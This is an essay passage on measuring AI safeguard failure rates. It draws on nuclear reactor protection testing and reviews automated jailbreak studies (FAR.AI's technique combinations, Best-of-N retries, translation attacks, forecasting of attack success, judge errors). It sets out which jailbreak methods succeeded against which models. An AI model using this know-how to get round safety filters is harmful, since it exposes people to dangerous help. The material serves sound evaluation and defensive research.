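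In their retrospect *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their 1993 paper set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show, though many people had cited it as proof of one. They say the limit depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available, and that cheaper computers had already made much longer tests possible. By then they saw more of the doubt as coming from other sources, such as whether the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests can be trusted. The same concern applies to automated tests of AI filters, where another 30,000 prompts cost little but a judge that misses half the failures makes the results from all of them unreliable.

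The retrospect also describes a dispute, then unresolved, over whether to use failure probabilities for design faults. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect are "dead set against" them. These practitioners regard the numbers as infeasible to obtain, a waste of effort, and a temptation to self-delusion, and would prefer to improve working practices without attaching a figure. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between two sets of practices means asking which leads to fewer accidents, and that nobody can argue about that for long without probabilities. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows, before a system goes into service, that there is little ground for confidence.

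The reply is convincing but limited. Developers still risk deluding themselves, most of all when tests are easy to run, because they can always produce a longer failure-free run and report a lower failure probability without learning anything new about the filter.

Tests with human attackers take a lot of labor. Clymer and colleagues define a novice's misuse attempt as one that takes more than two weeks. If every volunteer works for exactly two weeks and none succeeds, 95% confidence in a PFD below 10⁻¹ requires 30 volunteers, or a little over one person-year. A PFD below 10⁻² requires about 12 person-years, and one below 10⁻³ about 115. Reaching 10⁻⁵, the target in the earlier example of 1,000 attackers a year, would require about 11,500 person-years, and the filter would have to stay unchanged throughout the testing.

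## Where software has been tested against a failure target

Nuclear engineers have run thousands of random tests on real safety software. The main British case is Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that began operating in 1995 with a computer-based protection system. When a reading such as the coolant temperature crosses a limit, the system drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction and starts the pumps and valves that deal with the fault.

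### The figures at Sizewell B

Many national regulators want a plant to release radioactivity less than about once in a million years, according to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them may fail only once in ten million demands, a PFD of 10⁻⁷. This is a hundred times lower than the lowest PFD that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single system.

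Sizewell B divides protection between two systems. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, gives the required PFD as 10⁻³ for the computers and 10⁻⁴ for a hard-wired second system. If the two fail independently, their combined PFD is 10⁻⁷. According to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, the second system was meant to cover only "the less unlikely faults". Only the computers protect against rarer faults, but a PFD of 10⁻³ can be enough for these, because a fault that happens once in 10,000 years would coincide with a failure of the computers once in ten million years.

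So the system without software has the stricter figure. The study group thought engineers could be confident that a design was free of some kinds of logical fault only if it was extremely simple.

The reliability claimed for the computers had been reduced in stages. British practice allowed no claim better than a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁵ for any system made of identical redundant channels. Sizewell B has four channels running identical software, so one fault could defeat all of them. In 1991 the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, judged that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10⁻⁵ for software and set the limit at 10⁻⁴. It also wanted a margin between the PFD that the evidence was meant to demonstrate and the PFD that the plant needed. Engineers can find the PFD that the plant needs by varying the assumed value in its risk model and seeing how the total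 risk changes.

### How the tests worked

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme planned for the second half of 1992. The programme used random trajectory testing, with a representative set of the reactor's equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. A trajectory is the path that signals such as pressure and temperature follow as a fault develops. The harness feeds these signals to the protection system as if they came from the plant's sensors.

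Each test took about five minutes. At that speed, the 4,600 failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand take 16 days of continuous running. The 46,000 needed for 10⁻⁴ take more than five months, and testing for 10⁻⁵ would take over four years. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that testing might justify a claim of about 10⁻⁴, at considerable expense, but not a claim orders of magnitude better.

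Only a failure to shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state afterwards counted against the 10⁻³ target. Needless shutdowns had a separate limit. This made it fairly simple to decide whether a test had failed, although the decision still had to be correct for every test.

The regulator asked for a case with several "legs" based on different evidence, because it held that no demonstration of a failure figure by testing was yet well enough proven to be definitive. The legs included compliance with the nuclear software standard, a complete independent assessment of the finished product, and the random tests. Reviewers also checked that the code in the machine matched the code the programmers had written. Welbourne cites a total of 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or one person-year for every 400 lines.

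The British Computer Society still objected, telling the regulator in an open letter reported by The Independent that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. That was probably true, but a PFD of 10⁻³ doesn't require complete reliability. The more serious worry is that the tests might leave out a kind of fault. Littlewood and colleagues thought the possible demands on a reactor and their frequencies were well understood, but they also warned that many software failures happen in states the designers had thought impossible.

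Canada's Darlington plant has two computer-based shutdown systems, each with a claimed PFD of about 10⁻⁴. Its engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns using randomly generated fault trajectories. If no test failed and the faults were representative, these results support a PFD below about 3×10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, so the claim of 10⁻⁴ also had to rest on other evidence.

Real service provides far fewer demands than a simulator. Welbourne reports 100 plant-years of successful operation for a French protection system, also with a claimed PFD of about 10⁻⁴. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) assumes two demands a year for a nuclear plant. At that rate, the French system has faced 200 demands, as many as a simulator can produce in 17 hours. That record supports a PFD of only 1.5×10⁻².

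Four conditions made this testing feasible. Engineers could list the demands in advance, because a reactor can go wrong in a limited number of ways. They could estimate from physics and plant records how often each demand would occur. They could keep the software unchanged during testing. And they could tell whether it had worked by checking whether the reactor shut down in time.

### British nuclear practice today

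The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, has asked for more tests as they have become easier to run. For the protection system of the EPR, the reactor type under construction at Hinkley Point C, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000. If there are no failures, 5,000 tests are just enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, and 50,000 are just enough to support 10⁻⁴.

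The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wanted the tests done on the final version of the software, after the factory had finished its own tests. EDF's 2017 plan for Hinkley Point C, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, adopted both the number and the timing. The wait for the final version can be long. When ONR (2024) inspected the work in Germany, engineers were still doing functional tests on the first version, and the second was intended for the site.

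The university, whose researchers developed much of the method, says that the hard part was building random models of a plant's faults and defining tests that sample from them properly, rather than the statistics. In one trial on control software for a turret, statistical tests found every fault that standard testing had already found, and some new ones.

EDF also uses the method on small devices that contain software. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes several cases. In one, engineers tested a new controller for a valve that releases steam pressure. They built a computer model of the plant and randomly varied the volume of the steam pipes, the starting pressure, and how fast the pressure rose and fell. To judge whether each test passed, they compared the controller's behaviour with that of a model controller and of the old controller it was replacing. The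 tests revealed a wrong setting, and after the engineers corrected it, every test passed.

In another case, a detector had to raise an alarm if the strain in a component changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. It missed some changes just above the limit because the device rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation didn't mention. A steady rise of 10 units a second adds 70 units in seven seconds but only 50 in five. The engineers changed the configuration and ran more than 3,000 new tests, each about a minute long, without a failure.

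The target probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 10⁻² for the detector and its alarm panel together. EDF had no facility for running large numbers of tests on the two as a chain, so it tested each separately against a stricter target. This is sound because the chain's PFD can't exceed the sum of the two individual PFDs. With about 3,000 failure-free tests of each, the 95% upper limits on their PFDs add up to around 2×10⁻³.

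These cases also show how much the method depends on judgement. Experts chose the simplified strain patterns for the detector. For a set of motor protection relays, the engineers gave each of four protective functions a weight of 0.25 in every operating sequence, which looks more like a convention than a measurement. The alarm panel sometimes restarted or responded more slowly than expected, and even with a device this simple, EDF had to decide after the test whether that counted as a failure. After asking the manufacturer, it accepted the behaviour and added it to the operating instructions.

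The relay tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and supported a claim of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻². Preparation took three to six months, and running and analysing the tests took about another six.

EDF doesn't always try to estimate a probability of failure on demand (PFD). It tested the speed drives for its reactors' gas circulators by starting and restarting them under many plausible conditions, including those that most worried the engineers. Kuball classes this as enhanced functional testing, which can give qualitative confidence but not a PFD, because the tests don't follow the operational profile. Most attack tests on AI models are closer to this kind of testing.

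### Driverless miles

A PFD of 10⁻³ is useful in a reactor partly because demands are rare. Bertolino and Strigini assume 60 demands in a 30-year lifetime, which gives the system a 94% chance of never failing when needed. They compare this with a critical system in a car model that sells a million units. If each car makes 300 trips a year for ten years, the total is three billion trips. Even with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per trip, the chance that the system never fails in any car is only 5%.

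In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. With human drivers, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

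Driverless taxis have since made that distance seem much more achievable. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even with no deaths, those miles could rule out only death rates above about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. They provide much stronger evidence about injuries, which are far more common. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 100 million miles would be enough to clearly detect a fleet that injured half as many people.

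This kind of evidence doesn't require a written list of demands, because they arise on the road at their natural frequencies, at least in the cities where the taxis run. Crashes are also easy to recognise, although people may dispute who caused them. The weakness is that the company keeps changing the software as it adds miles, so the total combines results from different versions. Adding the miles together is reasonable if each update is at least as safe as the last, but this has not yet been shown for a new version.

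The injury figures can't simply replace the missing evidence on deaths, because a car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that shows up only at high speed.

### Image classifiers

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks' behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that the usual way of testing image-classification networks cannot produce a trustworthy failure rate.

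The best classifiers they cite are wrong about 1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even with five guesses per picture. If that were a PFD, it would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But the figure applies only to that collection, whose makers choose the categories, decide how many pictures to put in each, and fill them from search engines or with a camera. Statisticians call this quota sampling. It gives reliable results only under strict assumptions, including that the selection within each category is close to random and that the true size of each category is known from another source.

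Pictures that are easy to find tend to differ from what a camera records in use, for example by being better lit. Collecting more of them in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets by the same procedure as two well-known collections. Classifiers trained on the original collections did much worse on the new test sets.

They also emphasise that at least 10⁴⁰⁰ images are possible at a modest resolution, but this part of the argument is weaker. If test images are drawn truly at random, 3,000 tests without a failure support a PFD of 10⁻³ whether there are a million possible images or 10⁴⁰⁰. The result depends on whether anyone can draw them at random.

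Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital alone, if the images don't change much from year to year. The same should hold for a camera at a fixed point on a railway, although a year of its footage may not show any fallen trees. Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that nobody will ever have enough images is therefore too strong for a system that stays in one place and does one job.

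### An AI filter against the four conditions

| | Demands listed in advance | Known frequencies | Frozen version | Clear failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | No, roads supply them | In the cities served | No | Mostly |
| General image classifier | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| AI filter facing attackers | No | No | For short periods | Partly |

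Freezing the version during testing is the easiest condition for a filter to meet. A reactor test lasts minutes because the simulated fault has to unfold at its natural speed. A filter can judge a prompt in a second or less, and the developer can run many copies at once, so testing 50,000 prompts could take only hours. But full campaigns by human attackers take weeks, which is too long to freeze a filter that the developer updates daily.

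Whether the filter blocked a request is as clear as whether a reactor shut down, but whether an unblocked answer gave useful help is a matter of judgement. A developer could treat borderline answers as EDF treated the slow alarm panel, by deciding that they are acceptable and writing this into the specification. That may be right in a particular case, but each such decision lowers the measured PFD without improving the filter.

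Compiling the list of demands is much harder. EDF's engineers could describe a pressure fault with a few numbers and draw each of them at random, but the ways to ask for help with a weapon can't all be described like that. A random generator built from known jailbreaks would leave out those that people haven't invented yet.

Attacks on an AI safeguard have no naturally fixed frequency. A jailbreak that works tends to become more common, whereas a protection system that handles feedwater pump failures badly doesn't make the pumps fail more often.

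A filter's case is more like the reactor's if the claim covers only people who ask out of curiosity and don't disguise their requests. A developer could sample those requests from real traffic, as a hospital could sample its X-rays, and test one frozen version of the filter on them with specialists as judges. If the filter handled 3,000 of them without a failure, the developer could claim a PFD of 10⁻³ for those people. The developer would first have to find 3,000 such requests among perhaps billions of harmless ones, using a search that doesn't depend on the filter under test.

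## Evidence from automated attack experiments

People who disguise their requests are a harder case. Most of the evidence about them comes from programs that attack a model thousands of times. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that obtain the forbidden help.

This rate is a weighted average, like a PFD, but its weights come from the tester's mix of attacks rather than the operational profile. It equals the PFD only if real attackers use the same mix, and developers rarely know what mix attackers use.

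### A search through known techniques

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which FAR.AI attacked leading models with combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 core techniques carry the harmful request and can work alone. The rest alter the request or surround it with other material. There are more than 10⁸ valid combinations, so FAR.AI tested two samples. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques. One experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built another 500 by hand from the same 67 techniques.

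The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI dropped weak combinations early to avoid running every combination on every request. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

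| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

If a safeguard fails whenever a combination is universal, Grok 4.5's safeguards failed on 6.3% of the random sample and 77% of the expert's, a factor of 12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a factor of 26. These shares are not PFDs, but treating them as PFDs would put both models in the SIL 1 band on the random results and outside the scheme on the expert's. The models, requests and building blocks were the same in both cases, and only the person or program choosing the combinations differed.

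The expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. The success rates of the two samples had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helps attackers exploit the same weak spots more effectively. This result is partly a product of the design, because the expert had to use the same 67 blocks.

The first two costs are averages, the money FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,000 is a lower limit for searches that found none. Finding none is still statistically consistent with an expected count of up to about three in a sample of that size, so FAR.AI calculated the cost per jailbreak as if it had found three. A search ten times as long that also found nothing would have given a limit ten times as high. The limit is the same, $14,200, for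 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains and for the two weaker models in biology, where FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks. It therefore mostly reflects how much FAR.AI tested, and can't be used to rank the models that share it. All the costs also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

### How much zero in 1,000 leaves open

Unlike most testers of AI safeguards, FAR.AI sampled at random from a defined set of all valid combinations, much as the engineers at Sizewell B planned to draw faults for their reactor tests. The zero-failure formula therefore applies. None of the 1,000 sampled combinations was a universal jailbreak, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all valid combinations are. However, an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and this bound still allows for almost 300,000 among the 10⁸ combinations.

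If the true share were 0.3%, an attacker who tried 100 random combinations would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The clean result therefore supports a PFD below 10%, the weakest target that any SIL allows, only for campaigns of up to about 35 random combinations. Supporting a PFD of 10⁻³ against attackers who try 100 would require testing about 300,000 combinations without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's first stage tested each combination on 40 requests, which at this scale would mean 12 million prompts per model. A large developer could probably afford that. The result would still apply only to attackers who choose at random, and the results for Grok and Gemini suggest how much worse a safeguard may do against someone who chooses well.

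For that reason, the expert's 500 failed attempts against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are arguably the better evidence. Statistically, though, they only put an upper limit of 0.6% on the share of universal jailbreaks among the combinations this one person would pick.

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which query the model repeatedly and change according to its responses. Running these attacks for thousands of combinations takes a large number of queries. The researchers describe adaptive attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The two clean results therefore come from the type of attack least likely to succeed against those models.

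A system with "no universal jailbreak" can still fail, because a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count as universal. In a separate check, FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful help on one of the cyber requests at least once in ten tries. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of the requests before the model produced anything. That result would be more informative alongside the rate at which the service wrongly blocks harmless requests.

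The automated judge may also have missed some successful attacks. FAR.AI used a smaller OpenAI model to score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and then had people label 600 answers. Compared with those labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and fall short.

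FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Better filters are one likely reason, since the services behind Grok and Gemini blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests before the model answered. The judge doesn't miss every universal jailbreak in biology, because it passed ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. But its error rate in biology is so high that finding none is weaker evidence there than in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

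### From a thousand tries to ten thousand

FAR.AI tried each combination once per request, but real attackers can keep trying. Testing every safeguard with 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer tries.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, supplied the first well-known method. Their program makes small random changes to the form of a harmful request and sends the results to a model until one works or it has used up N tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of 159 requests when asked once without changes. The figure was 41% after 100 altered versions of each request and 78% after 10,000. Across text, image and audio models, the attack success rate after N tries roughly followed

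−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. A formula of this kind is a power law, and it appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and extended the line to the full run, up to 10,000 tries. The forecasts missed the measured rate by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that turned out weakest.

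When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they worked only about 20% of the time. In these experiments, the attacker benefits mostly from making many attempts, and a prompt that failed once may work if sent again.

### Why the simple retry formula fails

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gives a much steeper curve than the measured ones because it assumes that every request has the same chance p of succeeding on each try. If half the requests in a test set get through 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time, the average is about 5%. With p at 5%, the formula predicts that 99% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. But nearly all of the easy half and only 1% of the hard half will succeed, for a total of about 50%. After 10,000 tries, the total is only 82%.

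When requests vary widely in difficulty, the curve depends on how many are very hard. After N tries, most requests with a chance of success per try well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, and most of those well below it have not. If the share of requests with a chance below x shrinks in proportion to x^α, the share that has not succeeded after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(−α), which is a power law. A small α means many very hard requests and slow progress for the attacker.

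Measuring p for each request separately and applying the retry formula to each one replaces the averaging error with an error in the other direction. A request that never succeeds in 100 tries has an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. If its true chance of success is 0.5% per try, it has a 61% probability of failing all of the first 100 tries and a 99% probability of succeeding at least once within 1,000.

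### Fitting a distribution of difficulty

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with both errors by estimating the whole distribution of difficulty. They try each request a small number of times, n, and count the successes. They then assume that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and find the values that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 tries is then treated as evidence of a low chance of success rather than a chance of exactly zero.

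For large N, the Beta distribution leads to

attack success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. In practice Feng and colleagues get better results by starting from the rate they measured after n tries and using only α to extend it:

rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 80% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast success rate after 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 92%. After 10,000 tries it is about 97%.

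A test of the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge used 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the same testing effort when the retry formula was applied to each request separately. In one case the measured attack success rate was 92.6%, while the retry formula predicted 77.2% and the new method 89.4%. The new method's forecast was still too low in nine of the 12 cases, which makes a safeguard look better than it is.

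The ranking of attacks can also change with N, the number of tries per request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack program did better than random text changes on the first try, but random changes did better by the 15th. A developer who tests with only one try per request may focus on defending against the attack that is less effective over repeated tries.

### No fixed power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) tested the power law over a wider range and found that it doesn't hold. The longest runs used 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. Under the power law, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N tries falls as N^(−α), with α constant. In the tests, α rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. When α is 0.1, making ten times as many tries succeeds on only a fifth of the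 remaining requests, but when α is 2, it succeeds on 99% of them.

Biroli's explanation is that extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. The proposed statistical model gives each request a base barrier and adds a random barrier for each variation of it, using five fitted parameters to describe the full set of requests. It predicts that α keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of N. Fitted on up to 100 variations, it forecast the share of requests for which the safeguard still held in longer runs to within a factor of about 1.2 on both AI models. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and nearly 2 on the other.

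This fits the earlier errors, since a forecast with a fixed α will be too low if α keeps rising. But the evidence comes only from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the variations were random noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't add. Biroli also checked the pattern with ordinary text changes, and expects it to hold only when the attacker doesn't learn from earlier tries.

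At very large N the curve changes again. Once all the other requests have been broken, the average depends on the hardest one in the test set, and the share still unbroken drops exponentially. Other researchers had reported this drop as a law of jailbreaking. Biroli attributes it to the size of the test, because the drop came later when the set contained more requests. A set of 400 requests gives no information about requests harder than any it contains.

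### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

All of these curves come from models that fail often. A safeguard good enough for a SIL would allow no successful attacks in a small test, leaving no curve to fit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring how close each prompt came to succeeding.

Each prompt has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it. Most prompts have a tiny p. The danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values, and a larger set of prompts tends to contain higher ones.

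The method ranks the test prompts by the score −ln(−ln p), where p is a prompt's probability of success, and fits a straight line to the top ten scores against the logarithm of the prompt's rarity. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for hundred-year floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. On such a line, the worst prompt's −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its earlier value. The next two values are 6.1 and 4.1, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who sent the first 1,000 prompts once each would very likely have seen no successful attack.

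Jones and colleagues tested this method on prompts that a model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A factor of ten is the width of one SIL band, so these forecasts were off by roughly one level at most. Some errors were much larger, and the average across all forecasts was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst ten.

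The forecast requires future prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues limit it to attackers who don't adapt. Most of their tests also used the probability of one specific harmful sentence because it is quick to calculate, but producing that sentence is not the same as giving useful help. Even so, this is probably the most useful forecasting method for a strong safeguard, because if two filters each stop all 1,000 test prompts, it can show that one came close to failing, while an ordinary test would score them the same.

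### Faults in the measurements

Every forecast depends on the success rates that go into it, and several papers from 2026 found problems with those.

Many studies score one answer per prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled up to five and found more harmful answers each time they added samples. Where failures were rare, the estimates were unstable because they depended on a handful of cases. They suggest that about three answers per prompt reveal most of the harmful behaviour that an audit could practically observe. That may be enough for a routine audit of a small model, but it is too few to support a claim about a safeguard's failure rate. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41% at 100 tries to 78% at 10,000, an increase that a test with three answers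 per prompt would not have revealed.

More tries help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for estimating the result of N tries from M stored answers, of which k succeeded:

chance of at least one success = 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 stored answers, a random ten of them include a success 19% of the time. The arithmetic is valid for any 100 answers, even 100 copies of one, so either the prompts or the system's responses have to vary before the result can stand for a persistent attacker.

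The largest discrepancies in reported attack success rates come from how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging success. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The rule counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

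The researchers also asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. With a single answer per request, the share of requests with at least one success had been 0% on all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but the size of the effect depends on the judge.

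Biroli found a similar gap between two widely used judge models. On the same answers, one flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. People who read a sample of the flagged answers agreed with only 14% of the stricter judge's flags, compared with 79% of the other's. A developer could cut its reported failure rate by a factor of about 15 just by changing judges.

Published success rates also assume different attackers. Some attacks need access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service don't have, while others need only a chat window. Hughes and colleagues measured their rates for Google's Gemini models with the optional safety filter switched off, because an attacker could switch it off too. The number of tries often differs as well. In the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request could use up to 25 answers and succeeded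 64% of the time on one model, compared with 32% for an attack that used one answer. When they limited both attacks to five answers and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the other attack 66%.

Attack success rates are still useful, but each should be reported with the judge used, the number of tries and the assumptions about the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against the number of tries, and a second curve for the same requests sent without any jailbreak. The second curve shows how much of the success comes from repetition alone.

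### A claim about a named version and a named set of attacks

FAR.AI's experiment on Claude Fable 5 suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of random combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks would pass its three-stage test as universal jailbreaks in any of the five domains. This applies to the service as Anthropic ran it in the week of 13 July 2026. Anyone with the same tools could repeat the test and possibly disprove this claim. However, the claim covers attack techniques, and converting it into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) per campaign would require knowing which techniques attackers use, how many they try and how they adapt.

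FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is that no known or easily discoverable attack of the tested kinds works reliably against a developer's safeguards. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails the standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that meets it may still be insecure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". That seems the right way to interpret most automated attack experiments. The 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are firm evidence that its safeguards were weak, because each one is a working attack. Finding no jailbreaks for a model is much weaker evidence that its safeguards are strong.

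*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests. The benchmark sends a model the same requests with and without known jailbreaks and scores both sets of answers with the same judge. The drop in the share of safe answers is called the "Resilience Gap". This figure can mislead on its own, because a model that falls from 60% safe answers to 50% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 80%. The benchmark's record-keeping is more useful for supporting a failure claim. Each result comes with the versions of the model, the judge and the attack settings, plus a log of prompts and answers, and developers must repeat the test when the model changes or a new class of attack appears.

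FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok show why it matters to repeat tests on new versions. It tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later, using the same attacks. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but the tests found none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall for Grok 4.5.

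## Evidence from human red teams and bounties

The programs in these experiments mostly follow fixed recipes, whereas a person can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else. One can therefore object to any PFD for an AI safeguard, however many tests support it, because attackers choose their demands after studying the defence. This means that no operational profile stays fixed, and anyone can copy a technique that has worked once.

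Attackers do the most damage when they copy a jailbreak that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter faces 10,000 campaigns a year and normally fails on one in 1,000, or ten a year. Somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak, 30% of attackers adopt it, and the developer takes two weeks to block it. About 115 more campaigns succeed in those two weeks. The probability of failure on demand for the year rises from 0.1% to about 1.25%, and nearly all of it comes from one jailbreak that no test before its publication would have included.

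Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) described both problems in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Attackers invent inputs that nobody had imagined and abandon the ones that stop working. Some weaknesses also make further breaches easy after the first, so breaches come in clusters. But Littlewood and colleagues didn't think this ruled out using probability. To a system's owner, an ingenious attack looks much like a freak accident, because both are inputs the owner failed to anticipate. An attacker, who knows different things, will assign a different probability to the same attack.

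A developer can answer the objection by limiting the claim to one class of attackers, such as those described by an IEC 62443 security level, and recruiting testers from that class, though each newly published technique changes what those attackers can do. The developer could instead assume that the safeguards have failed completely and calculate how much harm follows before anyone can react. No attacker can do worse than that, though for a dangerous model the calculated harm may be intolerable. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring how much effort a breach takes.

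### Effort in place of time

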